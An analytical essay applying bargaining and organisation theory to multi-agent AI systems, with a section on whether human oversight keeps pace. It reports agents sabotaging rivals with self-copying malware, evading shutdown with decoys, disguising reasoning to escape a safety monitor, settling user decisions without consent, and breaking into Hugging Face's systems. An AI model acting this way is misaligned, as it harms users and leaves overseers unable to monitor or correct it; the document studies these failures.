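Two sides that disagree about who would win could correct their estimates by telling each other what they know, but each has a reason to exaggerate its strength or hide its plans. In 1904, Russian leaders were almost certain that they could defeat Japan, while the Japanese chief of staff put the odds at fifty-fifty if Japan attacked immediately. Fearon argues that Japan could not have corrected the Russians' estimate, because they would have had no reason to believe a boast about the quality of Japan's army, and explaining how Japan planned to win might have ruined the plan.

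A fight can also start when both sides agree about the odds, if A doesn't know how much fighting would cost B. Suppose B's cost is either 0.1 or 0.3. B will accept a demand of just under 0.7 in both cases. If A demands just under 0.9 instead, B gives in only if its cost is 0.3. Otherwise they fight, and A gets 0.5 on average. If A thinks the higher cost is more likely, the larger demand gives A more on average, so A may knowingly risk a fight. Asking B about its costs doesn't help, because B would claim they were low whether or not that was true.

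Parties may also be unable to commit to a deal. Fearon's example is two gunslingers who would both rather live in peace than duel, but would each most like to shoot the other in the back. Without a sheriff, neither can trust the other's promise. In the numerical example, suppose A wins 75% of the time if it strikes first and 45% if B does. A will attack unless peace gives it at least 0.65, and B will attack unless peace leaves A with at most 0.55. No split meets both conditions, although both sides would be better off with an enforceable deal.

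Repeated interaction can hold a cartel together, but it can't help the gunslingers, because whoever is shot first can't retaliate. Fearon doubts that first-strike advantages have often been large enough to cause a war by themselves, but they narrow the range of deals both sides would accept, which makes every other obstacle to a deal more serious.

Finally, the prize may be impossible to divide, like a throne that only one prince can occupy. Fearon finds this explanation less convincing, because the parties can usually pay compensation, take turns or draw lots. Mafia families have apparently used lotteries to share out construction contracts. Powell (2006) argues that the problem with indivisible prizes is really one of commitment. A lottery with the same odds as the fight would be better for both sides because it avoids the damage, but it works only if the loser accepts the result.

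*The Causes of War*, a university lecture outline, gives the costs of peace as another reason for war. Peace would cost more than war if each side had to spend 0.12 to guard its share but only 0.1 to settle the matter by fighting.

### Three agents told to convert one program

In an experiment that Anthropic calls a "turf war", three instances of the same model had instructions to convert the same Python program, which ran on a shared machine, to different languages (Rust, Go and TypeScript in the runs Anthropic describes). Each agent also had its own machine, and at first none knew that the others existed. Anthropic ran the experiment 120 times per model and watched each run for four hours.

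The conflict began with unexplained interference. Only one version of the program could be in use at a time, so an agent that installed its own version undid another's work. The other agent saw that something kept removing its work. All the models Anthropic tested quickly assumed that the others were obstructing them on purpose.

The other agents were indeed replacing its work, but because their users had asked for a different language. An agent that concludes it is under attack will see retaliation as self-defence, and the retaliation gives its targets better evidence that they are under attack too. The agents cut off one another's access, set up programs that repeatedly shut down their rivals' work, and disguised their own programs as harmless ones or as somebody else's. Anthropic describes some of what they built as increasingly aggressive malware that copied itself.

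Private information about strength is an unlikely cause of these fights, because three instances of one model have the same abilities and roughly the same means of attack. The agents lacked more basic information. Fearon's states know whom they are facing and what they are arguing about, but these agents had to discover that there was anybody to bargain with. They also had no obvious place to ask, so they had to improvise a channel, usually by leaving notes among the program's files. On OpenAI's message board, by contrast, an agent could post a HOLD or object to a plan.

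Discovering the rival was not enough to make an agent negotiate either. One Opus 4.6 agent worked out that another agent was installing a TypeScript version, a strong clue that the other agent had an assignment like its own. The Opus agent could have opened a negotiation. Instead, it planned to make its own version pass for the TypeScript one so that its rival would leave it alone.

Some agents saw the harm in what they were considering. A Mythos Preview agent noted that it had the power to lock the others out, and called this "very aggressive, potentially harmful to real colleagues". It weighed this against an endless contest that would make the program unusable for everyone. The choice resembles the problem of costly peace, in which a decisive fight looks less wasteful than guarding the prize forever. But the agent considered only force and continued conflict, when it could also have stopped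 to ask a person, which would probably have done much less harm.

### How the fights ended

Anthropic sorted the runs into four endings. The last column gives what each would normally mean for the three users whose instructions clashed:

| Ending | Definition | Result for the users |
|---|---|---|
| Force | One agent settles the matter by locking the others out | One gets the conversion, and the other two have agents that can't continue |
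| Withdrawal | All but one of the agents refuse to go on | One gets the conversion |
| Truce | All the agents agree on a way to end the conflict | Depends on the terms |
| Not settled | None of these happens within four hours | No version is secure |

Mythos 5 reached a truce in about 118 of its 120 runs (98%). Most runs with Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 ended by force or were still unresolved when time ran out, with dozens in the second group. Opus 4.8 and the Mythos models mostly settled within two hours. With 120 runs per model, the gap between Mythos 5 and the oldest models is too large to be due to chance.

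A truce became possible once the agents understood that the others were following conflicting instructions. In many of these runs, they left written apologies, removed their sabotage, explained how the conflict had arisen and asked for a human to step in. One Opus 4.8 agent wrote: "My peers have behaved with integrity. I behaved badly with the cloaked daemon." (A daemon is a program that runs in the background.)

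Nothing forced the agents to keep these agreements. As in the gunslingers' problem, an agent could have waited for the others to stand down and then installed its own version. Many runs settled anyway, which suggests that the newer models could rely on one another's promises to some extent, perhaps because each dealt with copies of itself. The test was short, though, since a truce that the agents reached after two hours had to last only two more.

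### Why ability and peacefulness came apart

The 98% figure makes Mythos 5 look more peaceful than it was, because it measures only how the fights ended. In some runs with Mythos Preview and Mythos 5, one agent won by force, then reversed what it had done and agreed to a truce. Anthropic counts these runs as truces, and reports that the Mythos models often locked out the others before they resolved the conflict productively. The share of runs in which no agent locked out another would better show how often the agents avoided force altogether.

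Anthropic concludes that models which are better at carrying out tasks do not necessarily coordinate better, and that they can take forceful action sooner. Fearon's bargaining range helps explain why. Suppose two agents both have full control of a shared machine and are so skilled that whichever strikes first wins 90% of the time. If winning is worth 1 and fighting reduces each agent's payoff by 0.1, A will attack unless peace gives it at least 0.8, and B will attack unless peace leaves A with at most 0.2, so no deal satisfies both. Making the agents equally skilled doesn't solve this, because the advantage belongs to whichever moves first. A stable deal would be possible only if fighting reduced each agent's payoff by more than 0.4.

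Truces come from a different ability, working out what the other agents are trying to do and how they will react. Anthropic thinks that Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 repeatedly failed at this, and that the failure produced the worst behaviour in the experiment. An agent can be good at one and poor at the other, but Mythos 5 seems to have been good at both, which would explain how it could lock out a rival quickly and still make peace with it afterwards. Winning may also have removed the pressure to act at once and given it time to find out who its opponents were, but Anthropic did not test this.

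An agent also has to judge when to stop following an instruction. Anthropic gives the example of a person who asks an agent to buy new shoes but also cares about the size and price, as any sensible shopper would know without being told. Similarly, a user who wants a program in Go presumably doesn't want the agent to sabotage a colleague's work to get it. A model that works for hours without help has learned to get around obstacles, and in the turf war the obstacle was another agent. Anthropic wants models that can make important decisions alone but also recognise when a person should decide, and it is still an open question how far one ability can grow without harming the other.

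The comparison between models can't show that ability caused any of this. All the models belong to Anthropic's Claude family, and each new version differed from the last in training as well as skill. In some runs, agents used force before making a truce, so an agent able to make peace does not always try that first.

### Tournaments with a favourite

In several runs, the Mythos 5 agents settled the dispute with a tournament. Each agent prepared a version of the program in its own language, they compared how well the versions performed, and the winner took over the codebase. This solves the problem of the indivisible prize much as a lottery would, by replacing a fight with a contest that takes far less effort.

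But someone has to choose what the contest measures. In a run that Anthropic quotes, the agent assigned to Rust looked for an objective test the others would accept, and expected Rust to win it. In its reasoning, the agent called the proposal "self-serving but genuinely principled" and warned against appearing to engage in "metric shopping", or picking the measure that gives the result one wants. The Go and TypeScript agents accepted the contest, lost, and gave up the codebase, abandoning their users' instructions.

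The losers accepted worse terms than bargaining theory would predict. Suppose winning is worth 1 and three equally strong agents each have a one-in-three chance of winning a fight that lowers each agent's payoff by 0.1. Fighting is then worth about 0.23 to each. If the Go agent has only a 5% chance of winning a tournament that tests speed, the tournament is worth 0.05 to it. An agent that cared only about its own assignment would refuse to take part and might propose drawing lots, which would be worth about 0.33 to each agent.

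The agents seem to have given weight to ending the conflict, or to a standard that sounded reasonable, as well as to their instructions. It seems unlikely that the Go agent failed to foresee the result, because it ran on the same model as the Rust agent and had presumably learned the same things about the two languages. Giving weight to these other aims also solved the commitment problem that Powell describes, since the losers kept their word although nobody could make them.

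The test made some sense, because speed is a common reason for moving a program from Python to Rust. But a company might choose TypeScript because its website already uses it, or Go because its programmers know it well. A performance test doesn't account for such reasons, and the agents settled the matter without asking the users which reasons applied.

### Whom a truce serves

*The Agents Called a Truce. Why Did the Users Still Lose?* (2026), a blog post about the experiment, points out that two of the three users lost the work they had asked for, and concludes that the delegation failed even though the truce succeeded.

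Some of that loss was unavoidable, because the instructions contradicted one another and at most one user could have had the program running in their chosen language. If one agent had won by force, the other two users would still have lost, and they would have had a damaged machine as well. Anyone who just needs the program to work gains from a quick settlement on almost any terms.

The blog post makes the stronger point that in the tournaments the agents took over two decisions that belonged to the users, which language to use and whether the work was finished. An agent representing someone in a dispute normally needs that person's consent to give up the claim. Anthropic sees this as part of a wider tradeoff, in which people gain from letting agents act alone but lose some of their ability to supervise and correct them.

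A truce in which the agents stop, clean up and ask for help leaves the decision with the users, but it delays the work, and the users may return to find nothing finished. The agents could have reduced this delay by making what they were fighting over easier to divide. Each could have completed its conversion in a separate copy of the program and let a person choose which copy to put into service. All three users would then have had most of what they asked for, and no agent would have had a reason to interfere with another.

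The 98% cannot be read as a success rate for users, because Anthropic's category of truce includes both tournaments, which take the decision away from users, and requests for human help, which return it to them.

### Was the conflict built in?

The same blog post objects that the researchers created the conflict by giving the agents contradictory tasks and enough control over the shared machine to lock one another out, two conditions that rarely occur together in normal use. On this view, the experiment is a stress test that can show how agents behave once a conflict has begun. Its figures, including the 98%, cannot be used to estimate how often conflicts occur or how they end in practice.

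This is right about the frequencies. Anthropic's statement that behaviour in real deployment inspired the design is, in effect, its reply. The statement gives no details, but the company's system card for Mythos 5, the safety report released with the model, describes a case that it also calls a "multiagent turf war". The shared name suggests that this case inspired the experiment, though Anthropic does not say so.

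The conflict arose by accident while Mythos 5 agents inside the company were solving mathematics problems. Faulty software sometimes started several of them in the same workspace, where they had to share files, tools and a limit on how many requests they could make. Many of the agents shut down the ones they were sharing with and tried to avoid being shut down themselves by disguising their programs, launching decoys and running scripts to remove duplicates.

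The mathematics agents' instructions did not contradict each other. Each agent could solve its own problem without stopping the others from solving theirs, and they could have divided the request limit between them. This kind of fight can therefore start without deliberately incompatible goals, just because agents share a workspace without knowing it. That is a much easier mistake for a company to make than giving three agents opposite orders.

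Some of the agents also mistook a conflict with other agents for an attack by a safety system. They believed that the system was scanning their reasoning for certain keywords and shutting them down because of it, so they began to reason in what they called a "disguised vocabulary". This would have made it harder for people who rely on reading that reasoning to find out what was wrong.

Anthropic observed only this one case, in its internal traffic. Its monitoring found agents getting around restrictions in less than 0.01% of the responses it checked, and conflicts between agents were even rarer. But the conflict rate covers all the traffic, including agents working alone, which have no other agent to conflict with. The rate could be far higher among agents that share a workspace without knowing it, but Anthropic has not published that figure.

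## What organisation theory explains and where agents differ

Like agents, people who share a workplace duplicate work, misunderstand one another and fight over resources. Organisation theory studies how companies, hospitals and governments deal with these problems, and several of its ideas can be used to predict how agents will behave. Some of these predictions hold, but others fail because they depend on facts about employees that are not true of agents.

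### How tasks depend on one another

In *Organizations in Action* (1967), the sociologist James Thompson distinguished three ways the parts of an organisation can depend on one another. In pooled interdependence, each part works separately and only the total matters, as with the branches of a bank. In sequential interdependence, one part's output is the next part's input, as on an assembly line. In reciprocal interdependence, each part's output affects the others, as when an airline's maintenance crews hand over aircraft to its flight crews and later get them back in need of repair. Thompson argued that pooled work needs only common rules, sequential work needs a plan, and reciprocal work needs people to keep adjusting to one another.

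Agents should therefore struggle most with reciprocal work, and they do. Anthropic's agents had much more trouble building a game together than searching for software flaws. In the paired programming tasks of Mediratta and colleagues, agents did much better when they took turns, which made the work sequential.

Thompson's remedy for reciprocal work was to let those doing it adjust to each other as they went. This helped agents much less when they could only exchange messages. Thompson also advised putting closely dependent jobs in the same small group. With agents, a designer can go further and merge two agents into one that does both jobs, which a company can't do with two employees. This was the cheapest and most successful arrangement for those tasks.

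### Organisations as processors of information

Jay Galbraith, a theorist of organisation design, argued in the 1970s that the less people know about a task in advance, the more information they must exchange while doing it. A hierarchy handles this by passing unexpected problems up to a manager, until the manager has too many to deal with. The organisation can then reduce the need for exchange by allowing more time and resources or by creating self-contained units, or it can increase its capacity to handle information through better information systems or direct contact between units.

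The need to exchange information can grow much faster than the number of agents. A group of n agents has n(n − 1)/2 pairs, which is 45 for ten agents and 499,500 for a thousand. If one of the thousand agents leads and the others communicate only with it, there are just 999 links, but everything the agents exchange has to pass through the lead's limited context.

Three of Galbraith's remedies have close parallels among agents. The newer Claude models in the game experiment created self-contained units by keeping to their own files, and a shared graph of unproved statements gave the agents working on Fermat's Last Theorem a better information system. Direct contact through messages has worked less well. The unread guides in the AI Village add the qualification that storing information increases a group's capacity only if the agent that needs it reads it. These parallels were drawn after the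 fact, since nobody designed the experiments to compare Galbraith's remedies.

### Supervision, standards and mutual adjustment

Henry Mintzberg's *The Structuring of Organizations* (1979) describes five ways to coordinate work. People can adjust to one another informally, or one person can supervise the rest. An organisation can also standardise the steps of the work, the results it expects, or the skills of the people who do it. Mintzberg expected small groups to rely on informal adjustment and to move to supervision and then to standards as they grow, but to return to informal adjustment for the most complex work.

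OpenAI's message board followed this order only roughly. It began with a request for help, gained a coordinator about ten hours later, and eventually had rules such as HOLD and VETO. But the agents adopted a standard message format within hours, before the coordinator arrived.

Standardised skills may explain why that was so easy. A surgeon and an anaesthetist can work together with few words because each knows from training what the other will do. Agents running on one model have the same training, which would also help explain how the simulated robots agreed on destinations without negotiating. The theory predicts that such groups will talk less to coordinate, but nobody has yet isolated this effect by comparing same-model and mixed-model groups on the same work.

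### Disputes about the task and disputes between people

Researchers who study teams distinguish disagreement about the task from personal conflict. Jehn (1995) found that personal conflict harmed work groups, while disagreement about the task could help when the task was not routine. But a later review by De Dreu and Weingart (2003) found that teams with more of either kind tended to perform worse. One reason may be that people mistake disagreement about the task for a personal attack. Simons and Peterson (2000) found that the two kinds of conflict were less closely linked in management teams whose members trusted one another.

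If agents make the same mistake, a clash between their instructions should escalate when they see it as hostility and calm down when they recognise its cause. Anthropic's turf war, which was purely about the task, fits this prediction. The agents fought while they assumed they were being obstructed deliberately, and reached truces after they recognised that their instructions conflicted. A stronger test would be to tell only some groups about the conflicting instructions at the start, then compare how often the informed and uninformed groups fight.

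### When it pays to divide the work

In *The Nature of the Firm* (1937), the economist Ronald Coase asked why companies exist if markets can coordinate people through prices. He answered that using a market has costs, such as finding out prices and negotiating contracts. A company grows until organising one more transaction internally costs as much as carrying it out on the market.

Liu (2026), in *The Organizational Behavior of Agentic AI*, applies this reasoning to the boundaries between agents. What has to cross them is context, and it is costly to transfer, summarise and check. Dividing the work is worthwhile if

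ΔG > ΔC + ΔK + ΔR

Here ΔG is the gain from specialisation, parallel work, diversity and checking. ΔC is the added overhead of moving context, ΔK is the added computation and ΔR is the added risk.

Liu argues that copying human structures often raises ΔC without raising ΔG. A human manager saves other people's attention and has authority that comes from employment and accountability, whereas a manager agent may only summarise its subagents' work, losing detail each time. A committee of agents running on the same model may produce several wordings of one opinion instead of combining different experiences as a committee of people can.

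To test this, Liu compared seven arrangements on 8,000 simulated tasks and ran four of them with real models. The simulated figures are differences from a single agent. The real ones come from 12 runs per arrangement with GPT-4.1 mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Haiku 4.5:

| Arrangement | Efficiency in simulation, relative to one agent | Quality in real runs | Efficiency in real runs |
|---|---|---|---|
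| One agent | 0 | 92.0 | 81.4 |
| Pipeline of specialists | −4.3 | 89.0 | 39.9 |
| Manager and subagents | −7.9 | not run | not run |
| Committee debate | −12.7 | not run | not run |
| Market with contracts | 0.0 | not run | not run |
| Shared memory | +7.6 | 94.1 | 45.1 |
| Structure chosen for each task | +11.4 | 92.6 | 53.6 |

The simulation is weak evidence against hierarchies and committees, because Liu decided in advance how much each task feature would add to the costs and gains. The real runs also contradict the simulation's result that shared memory and the adaptive structure beat a single agent, because the single agent was by far the most efficient in those runs.

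Even that result depends on how Liu defines efficiency:

efficiency = quality × success rate / (1 + λ × cost)

The weight λ sets how much cost matters, and the cost includes moving context between agents, which a single agent never does. Shared memory produced slightly better work than the single agent, but the cost adjustment divided its score by about 2.1 and the single agent's by about 1.1. A law firm might accept the extra cost for a better contract review. The single agent also succeeded in all 12 of its runs, so a team had little room to improve on it. With two weaker open models, a pipeline raised quality from 68.6 to 76.2, though each figure comes from only eight runs.

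### Letting agents choose their own roles

In the largest of these experiments, Dochkina (2026), in *Drop the Hierarchy and Roles*, tested groups of 4 to 256 agents on invented business tasks, such as planning a company's move to a new security system. The study tried eight ways of coordinating but reports results for only four. A separate language model scored the work from 0.25 to 1:

| Method | What an agent knows when it contributes | 8 agents, GPT-4.1 mini | 16 agents, Claude Sonnet 4.6 |
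|---|---|---|---|
| Sequential | The finished work of every earlier agent | 0.724 | 0.875 |
| Coordinator | The role that one agent has assigned to it | 0.640 | 0.767 |
| Broadcast | The roles the others intend to take | 0.510 | not reported |
| Shared | The roles agents took in past tasks | 0.503 | not reported |

In the sequential method, agents took turns in a fixed order but chose their own roles and could decline to contribute. This method also beat the coordinator by about 12% with two open models, DeepSeek v3.2 and GLM-5.

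Dochkina concludes that agents should get a mission and a procedure instead of assigned roles. But sequential agents could also read what the others had done, while the coordinator's agents worked at the same time and could not, as the second column of the table shows. The sequential method's advantage may come from that information and have little to do with hierarchy. An experiment could separate the two by having a coordinator assign roles to agents that then work in turn. Like any form of turn-taking, the sequential method is also slow for large groups.

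Dochkina also counted 5,006 different role names among groups of eight agents, and presents this as a sign that agents invent new specialities for each task. A language model can easily give familiar work a new title, so the count is a poor measure of how much the agents' contributions differed.

### One manager with the power to reject work

*Loop-Back Authority in LLM Agent Teams* (Agachan, van Duijn and Zohrehvand, 2026) reports a smaller experiment that varied only the manager's authority. Teams made up of a researcher, an analyst, a writer, a critic and a manager wrote business reports about 43 laptops, using product specifications and customer reviews. A flat team and a hierarchical team each wrote one report on every laptop, with the same models in the same roles. The manager could only comment in the flat team, but in the hierarchical team it could send work back for revision up to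 twice per report.

Five language models judged the reports on a scale from 1 to 5. Flat teams scored 4.72 for usefulness, compared with 4.62 for hierarchical teams, and did slightly better on clarity. The hierarchical teams used 51.5% more tokens.

Agachan and colleagues traced the difference to the revisions. The hierarchical writer's first draft was statistically indistinguishable from the flat team's report. After the manager sent it back, the writer typically kept 88% of the text and added hedging words such as "may" and "could". The final reports contained 53% more of these words than the flat teams' reports. The manager's instructions made the writing less firm, whereas Koçak, Levinthal and Puranam had theorised that a leader makes a team's conclusions firmer, at the risk of settling on a poor answer too soon.

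The loss of quality is less certain than the change in wording. The difference was only a tenth of a point, and the judges were language models that may share a bias against hedging. Two people compared 20 pairs of reports, chose the flat team's report in 21 of the 39 judgements that weren't ties, and often disagreed with each other. The evidence may also have justified some of the added caution.

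The paper concludes that a manager's authority helps when the manager can verify the work and harms when the manager can only give an opinion. The experiment supports only the second claim. The reports' technical specifications were easy to check, but 85 of the 86 reports already stated all of them correctly, so managers had almost no errors in them to fix.

### Who is accountable

Office guidelines often recommend making one person accountable for each result. Chen, Song and colleagues tested this in *Toward an Organizational Science of Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) by moving the "accountable" label from a team's chair to its critic without changing its members. Their software also lets a designer choose among Mintzberg's five methods, but they did not test those separately.

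The accountability label could not affect the answer when the team voted or debated, because those procedures ignored it. When the procedure had the accountable agent write the final answer, moving the label raised scores on questions that combine facts from several documents, from 0.34 to 0.42 in one set of runs and to 0.48 in another. The chair and the critic ran on different models, so the label worked by changing which model wrote the answer, not by making either agent more careful.

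Each score comes from ten questions, repeated three times. The direction of the effect was the same in every repeat, which is better evidence than its size. The best placement was different on other data sets and with other models, and Chen and colleagues conclude that designers have to find it by testing.

They also compared whole team designs, including one based on the government of Tang-dynasty China. Scores on maths problems differed by up to 0.20 between designs, but this is weak evidence that the design mattered, because scores from identical teams differed by about 0.17 within a single round of runs. No team clearly outperformed the best single model.

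### Why the studies disagree about hierarchy

These studies use "hierarchy" for several kinds of authority. Dochkina's coordinator assigned roles, the manager in the laptop experiment rejected work, and Chen's accountable agent wrote the answer. One kind could help a team even if another harms it. When Anthropic told a group of agents to take assignments from a "CEO", it made little difference, perhaps because the agents struggled mainly with combining code, which the title didn't make easier.

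The task probably matters too. Agachan and colleagues cite one earlier study in which layered teams did better at reading comprehension and another in which flat teams did better at commonsense and social reasoning. They suggest that hierarchy helps when a manager can easily check an answer. This is plausible, but they also write that earlier comparisons used tasks with short, checkable answers, which would include the tasks on which flat teams did better.

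Dochkina instead emphasises the model. In one test, Sonnet 4.6 agents scored 3.5% higher when they chose their own roles, while GLM-5 agents scored 9.6% lower. Dochkina concludes that only strong models benefit from autonomy, but two models are too few to establish a capability threshold. When GLM-5 agents could read one another's finished work, they did better choosing their own roles than under a coordinator, so the procedure matters as well as the model.

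None of these experiments varies the task, the model and the manager's powers independently, so they can't show how much each contributes. *When Agents Evolve, Institutions Follow* (2026) makes a similar criticism of the software for building agent teams, where each system demonstrates one structure without a controlled comparison. For now, the best-supported advice is only that managers unable to check the work should not have the power to order revisions.

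### When a team is less ethical than its members

Forming a team can change agents' alignment as well as their efficiency. *AI Organizations can be more effective but less aligned than individual agents* (Shen, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) compared teams with single agents running on the same model. In ten tasks, the agents acted as a consultancy advising a client whose business goal conflicted with ethics. These tasks drew on real cases brought by US regulators. In one, the client was a regional bank that wanted to increase its profits, a problem that a real lender had addressed with discriminatory loans. In two programming tasks, the agents built a news recommender, where false stories attracted more views, and a system for deciding which hospital patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection.

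With Claude Opus 4.1, teams met the business goals better but behaved less ethically. Ethical behaviour in the consultancy meant following Anthropic's published principles for Claude. In the programming tasks, it meant recommending fewer false stories and missing fewer cases of sepsis.

Single agents scored 2.92 points higher than teams on ethics, on a scale from 1 to 7. Only about a fifth of this gap arose because single agents refused more of the consultancy tasks and a refusal got a perfect ethics score. Without refusals, the gap was 2.27 points. Human raters, who did not know whether a team had written a proposal, also judged the teams' proposals less ethical.

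Shen and colleagues found two likely causes in the transcripts. Managers divided the work into narrow tasks and often left out the ethical constraints, so an agent asked for a financial projection considered only the finances. A single agent could see the whole problem. Galbraith's theory would predict such a loss, because the manager had not passed on information the subagent needed.

Objections also failed to spread. In the consultancy, agents ignored emails that raised ethical concerns and then stopped writing to the senders. In one run of the news task, an agent wrote a fairly balanced ranking method but then approved a colleague's plan to maximise misinformation. Shen and colleagues compare this to diffusion of responsibility, in which people do less about a problem because they expect someone else to deal with it.

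The shape of the team made little difference. The researchers sampled 90 consultancies with 3 to 16 agents, and hierarchies scored slightly lower on both business and ethics. The model mattered much more. This table shows how much lower teams scored than single agents on ethics, on a scale from 0 to 1:

| Task | Claude Opus 4.1 | Claude Opus 4.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Consultancy | 0.483 | 0.045 |
| News recommender | 0.142 | 0.142 |
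| Sepsis treatment | 0.154 | 0.007 |

The gap nearly disappeared in two settings. It did not shrink in the third, because Opus 4.5 made single agents and teams more ethical by the same amount. GPT models showed no consistent gap, though GPT-4.1 scored low on ethics even when it worked alone. The result therefore does not hold for teams in general, and both Claude models are now old. But it shows that tests of a single agent can miss problems that appear in a team. Anderson makes the same point about other safety properties. For example, a group may lack the willingness to accept correction even if every member has it.

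### How agents differ from employees

Many structures in human organisations exist because skilled people are scarce and slow to train. By contrast, a company can start a hundred copies of an agent, each with the same context, and give them other work an hour later. This removes one reason for permanent departments and fixed job titles, but any mistaken belief in the original agent's context will be in every copy.

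Communication has a different relative cost too. People often spend an hour in a meeting to avoid wasting a week, but Anthropic observes that for agents, passing on context costs about as much as acting on it. Suppose a discussion costs c and prevents a duplicated job that costs w and would otherwise occur with probability p. The discussion is worthwhile if

p × w > c

If two employees spend an hour each discussing a 40-hour job, c is 2 and w is 40, so the discussion is worthwhile if the chance of duplication is above 5%. If c is about equal to w, as it may be for agents, even near-certain duplication barely justifies the discussion. This is a reason to let agents sometimes do the same work twice, unless they could damage each other's work, because a clash could then do much more harm than repeating the job.

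Employees usually bring different experience to a review, while agents running on the same model share its tendencies and often make the same errors. Liu suggests that two agents with different models and independent evidence can be more diverse than five that share a model, instructions and sources.

Agents also have no career, lasting reputation or legal liability. An employer can promote or dismiss an employee, and a court can hold a person responsible for harm, but in agent systems only the people and companies behind the agents can be held responsible. Much of organisation theory is about giving people reasons to work well, and few of those reasons apply to agents. Yet agents do respond to authority. The writer agent in the laptop experiment revised its reports when told to, even though refusing would have had no consequences for it.

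Some supposed differences may not last. In a paper dated 1 July 2026, Liu wrote that agents do not "form informal coalitions". A week later, agents on OpenAI's message board began to do something very similar, recruiting volunteers and following coordinators nobody had appointed. These agents had no careers or salaries, so a group can develop some of the behaviour of a human organisation without the motives that usually explain it.

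### Borrowing from human organisations

In *Reliable agent engineering should integrate machine-compatible organizational principles*, Xian, Gabison and colleagues (2025) argue for adapting organisation theory to agents. They propose counting a principle as useful if a system that follows it performs better, on average over a set of tasks, than the same system with a baseline principle. A designer who gives a team of agents a manager would then have to show that the manager improves the team's average performance.

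They recommend considering the principle that growth brings both savings and new costs. Large companies can specialise and share resources, but they also need more communication and supervision. Dochkina's results fit this principle. Increasing a group from 64 to 256 agents cost 4.6 times as much and did not improve its work, and about 45% of the agents in the largest group stayed idle. However, the tasks were easy and the smaller group had already scored 0.964 out of 1, so harder work might justify more agents.

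Xian and colleagues also discuss medical systems, which can divide agents by speciality, like hospital departments, or by step, such as collecting information and then checking a diagnosis. Hospitals need specialities partly because no doctor can learn all of medicine. That reason is weaker for a model trained on texts from every field. Dividing the work by step lets people see at which step an error entered, and this benefit doesn't depend on human limits.

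*Escaping the Anthropomorphic Trap* (2026) argues against copying human hierarchies and calls the result a "phantom bureaucracy". In its example, a team of agents with the job titles of a software company receives a request for a feature that contradicts earlier decisions. A human developer would remember those decisions and object. The team lacks the shared memory that makes these roles useful, so the developer agent doesn't know about the decisions. It builds the feature well, and the testing agent approves it.

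This is a strong argument against relying on job titles alone, but the failure comes from missing memory, so a team without a hierarchy could make the same mistake. A searchable record of past decisions might prevent it in either kind of team, if the agents consulted it.

The two papers disagree less than their titles suggest. Xian and colleagues accept that agents are fundamentally different from employees, and *Escaping the Anthropomorphic Trap* accepts that familiar structures are useful where agents deal with people. For example, when agents review a contract for a law firm, a lawyer is still responsible for the advice. The agents can divide the work in any way that is efficient, but the lawyer needs to know which evidence supports each conclusion and who can approve the next step.

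## Whether human oversight can keep pace

Oversight is people's ability to notice, understand and stop what agents are doing. People who say that groups of agents develop too fast for oversight usually have several difficulties in mind. Agents act quickly, write more than people can read, and copy what other agents start. Their messages are hard for outsiders to understand, and a group can have properties that no check on a single agent reveals. These difficulties need different remedies, and some mattered much more than others in the incidents of 2026.

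### What people did while the agents worked

The dates that METR gives for the Hugging Face incident can be set beside what people were doing at the time:

| Date in 2026 | Agents | People |
|---|---|---|
| 26 June | Gain administrator access to OpenAI's software store | |
| 4 July | Overload the store and cause an outage | |
| 5 July | | OpenAI starts a security investigation |
| 6 July | | OpenAI replaces the store, which erases the first message board |
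| 7 July | Start the new tests | OpenAI approves the restart |
| 8 July | Set up a new board | |
| 10–11 July | Find login details for Hugging Face, then break in | OpenAI launches more agents |
| 12 July | Stop in large numbers at the same moment, for unknown reasons | |
| 13 July | | Hugging Face cuts off the remaining agents |
| By 19 July | Gain administrator access to some of OpenAI's own computers | |
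| 20 July | | OpenAI connects its agents with the break-in |

OpenAI's staff were investigating the outage within a day, paused some evaluations and had a new store running a day later. But they were fixing the flaw that had let agents become administrators, and according to Anderson they erased the first message board without detecting it. The first agents in METR's records started at about 21:00 UTC on 7 July, and within 20 hours agents in the same test were exchanging messages again. The company had stopped the agents long enough to investigate, but it restarted them without knowing what they had been using the store for.

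The worst of the attack happened over a weekend. An agent found a better way into Hugging Face at 04:40 UTC on Saturday 11 July, which was Friday evening in San Francisco, and Hugging Face shut the agents out on Monday. METR's agreement with OpenAI excluded the quality of OpenAI's response, so METR's report can't show whether the weekend delayed anyone.

Anderson reports that OpenAI had deliberately disabled its monitoring systems during these evaluations, so they are not a clean test of whether people could have kept up. OpenAI had also switched off the filters that normally block dangerous cybersecurity work by GPT-5.6 Sol. METR did not test the filters' effect but thinks they would probably have blocked many steps of the attack. More than eleven days passed between the new board's first message and OpenAI's discovery, but because the monitors were off, this is a poor estimate of how long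 a working monitor would need.

Less is known about the German wikis. The agents in the main study posted there in May and June, and outside researchers made the episode public on 4 September, more than two months later. Axios reports that OpenAI has acknowledged the wiki, but doesn't say when the company noticed it. Without that date, it is hard to tell whether the activity ended in June because OpenAI stopped the agents or because the tests finished. It is also unclear whether OpenAI knew about the posts over the summer and chose not to publish. Thomas Larsen, one of the researchers who exposed the episode, told Axios that OpenAI should have reported it immediately.

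One person, the wiki's moderator, did respond while it was going on. He or she deleted almost all of the agents' pages, but by then a typical page had existed about 180 times as long as a typical username stayed active.

### How fast a group changes direction

For a person overseeing a thousand agents, how quickly the whole group takes up something new matters more than how quickly each agent acts. An agent can take an action in seconds, but the person doesn't need to approve each one.

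On 11 July, about 20% of the agents on the board were working on Hugging Face when one of them showed that it could read files on the company's servers. Participation was climbing steeply by 06:00 and jumped again around noon. By 16:00, a little over eleven hours after the discovery, most of the board's messages concerned the attack. That is plenty of time for an on-call engineer to answer an alarm, but far too little for a weekly review or a procedure that needs three departments to agree.

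A delay in human oversight matters more when a practice spreads from agent to agent. Suppose five agents adopt a practice and the number doubles every hour. An overseer who notices after two hours has 20 agents to deal with, compared with 640 after seven hours. By then, removing the agents that started it may achieve little, because the rest can learn it from one another or from the messages left behind.

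Growth on the board was slower than this. The number of agents posting rose by less than half between the third hour and the sixth, and many of the later arrivals came from new batches that OpenAI launched without knowing that the group existed. The company could have slowed the spread by holding back the next batch, which requires no special skill at reading agents' messages.

### Reading 70,000 messages

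METR counts more than 70,000 messages and files on the main board between about 23:00 on 8 July and the end of 13 July, a period of 121 hours:

70,000 / 121 ≈ 580 per hour

A person who spends ten seconds on each message can read 360 an hour. Someone who started with the first message and read without a break would still have had about 26,000 unread at the end.

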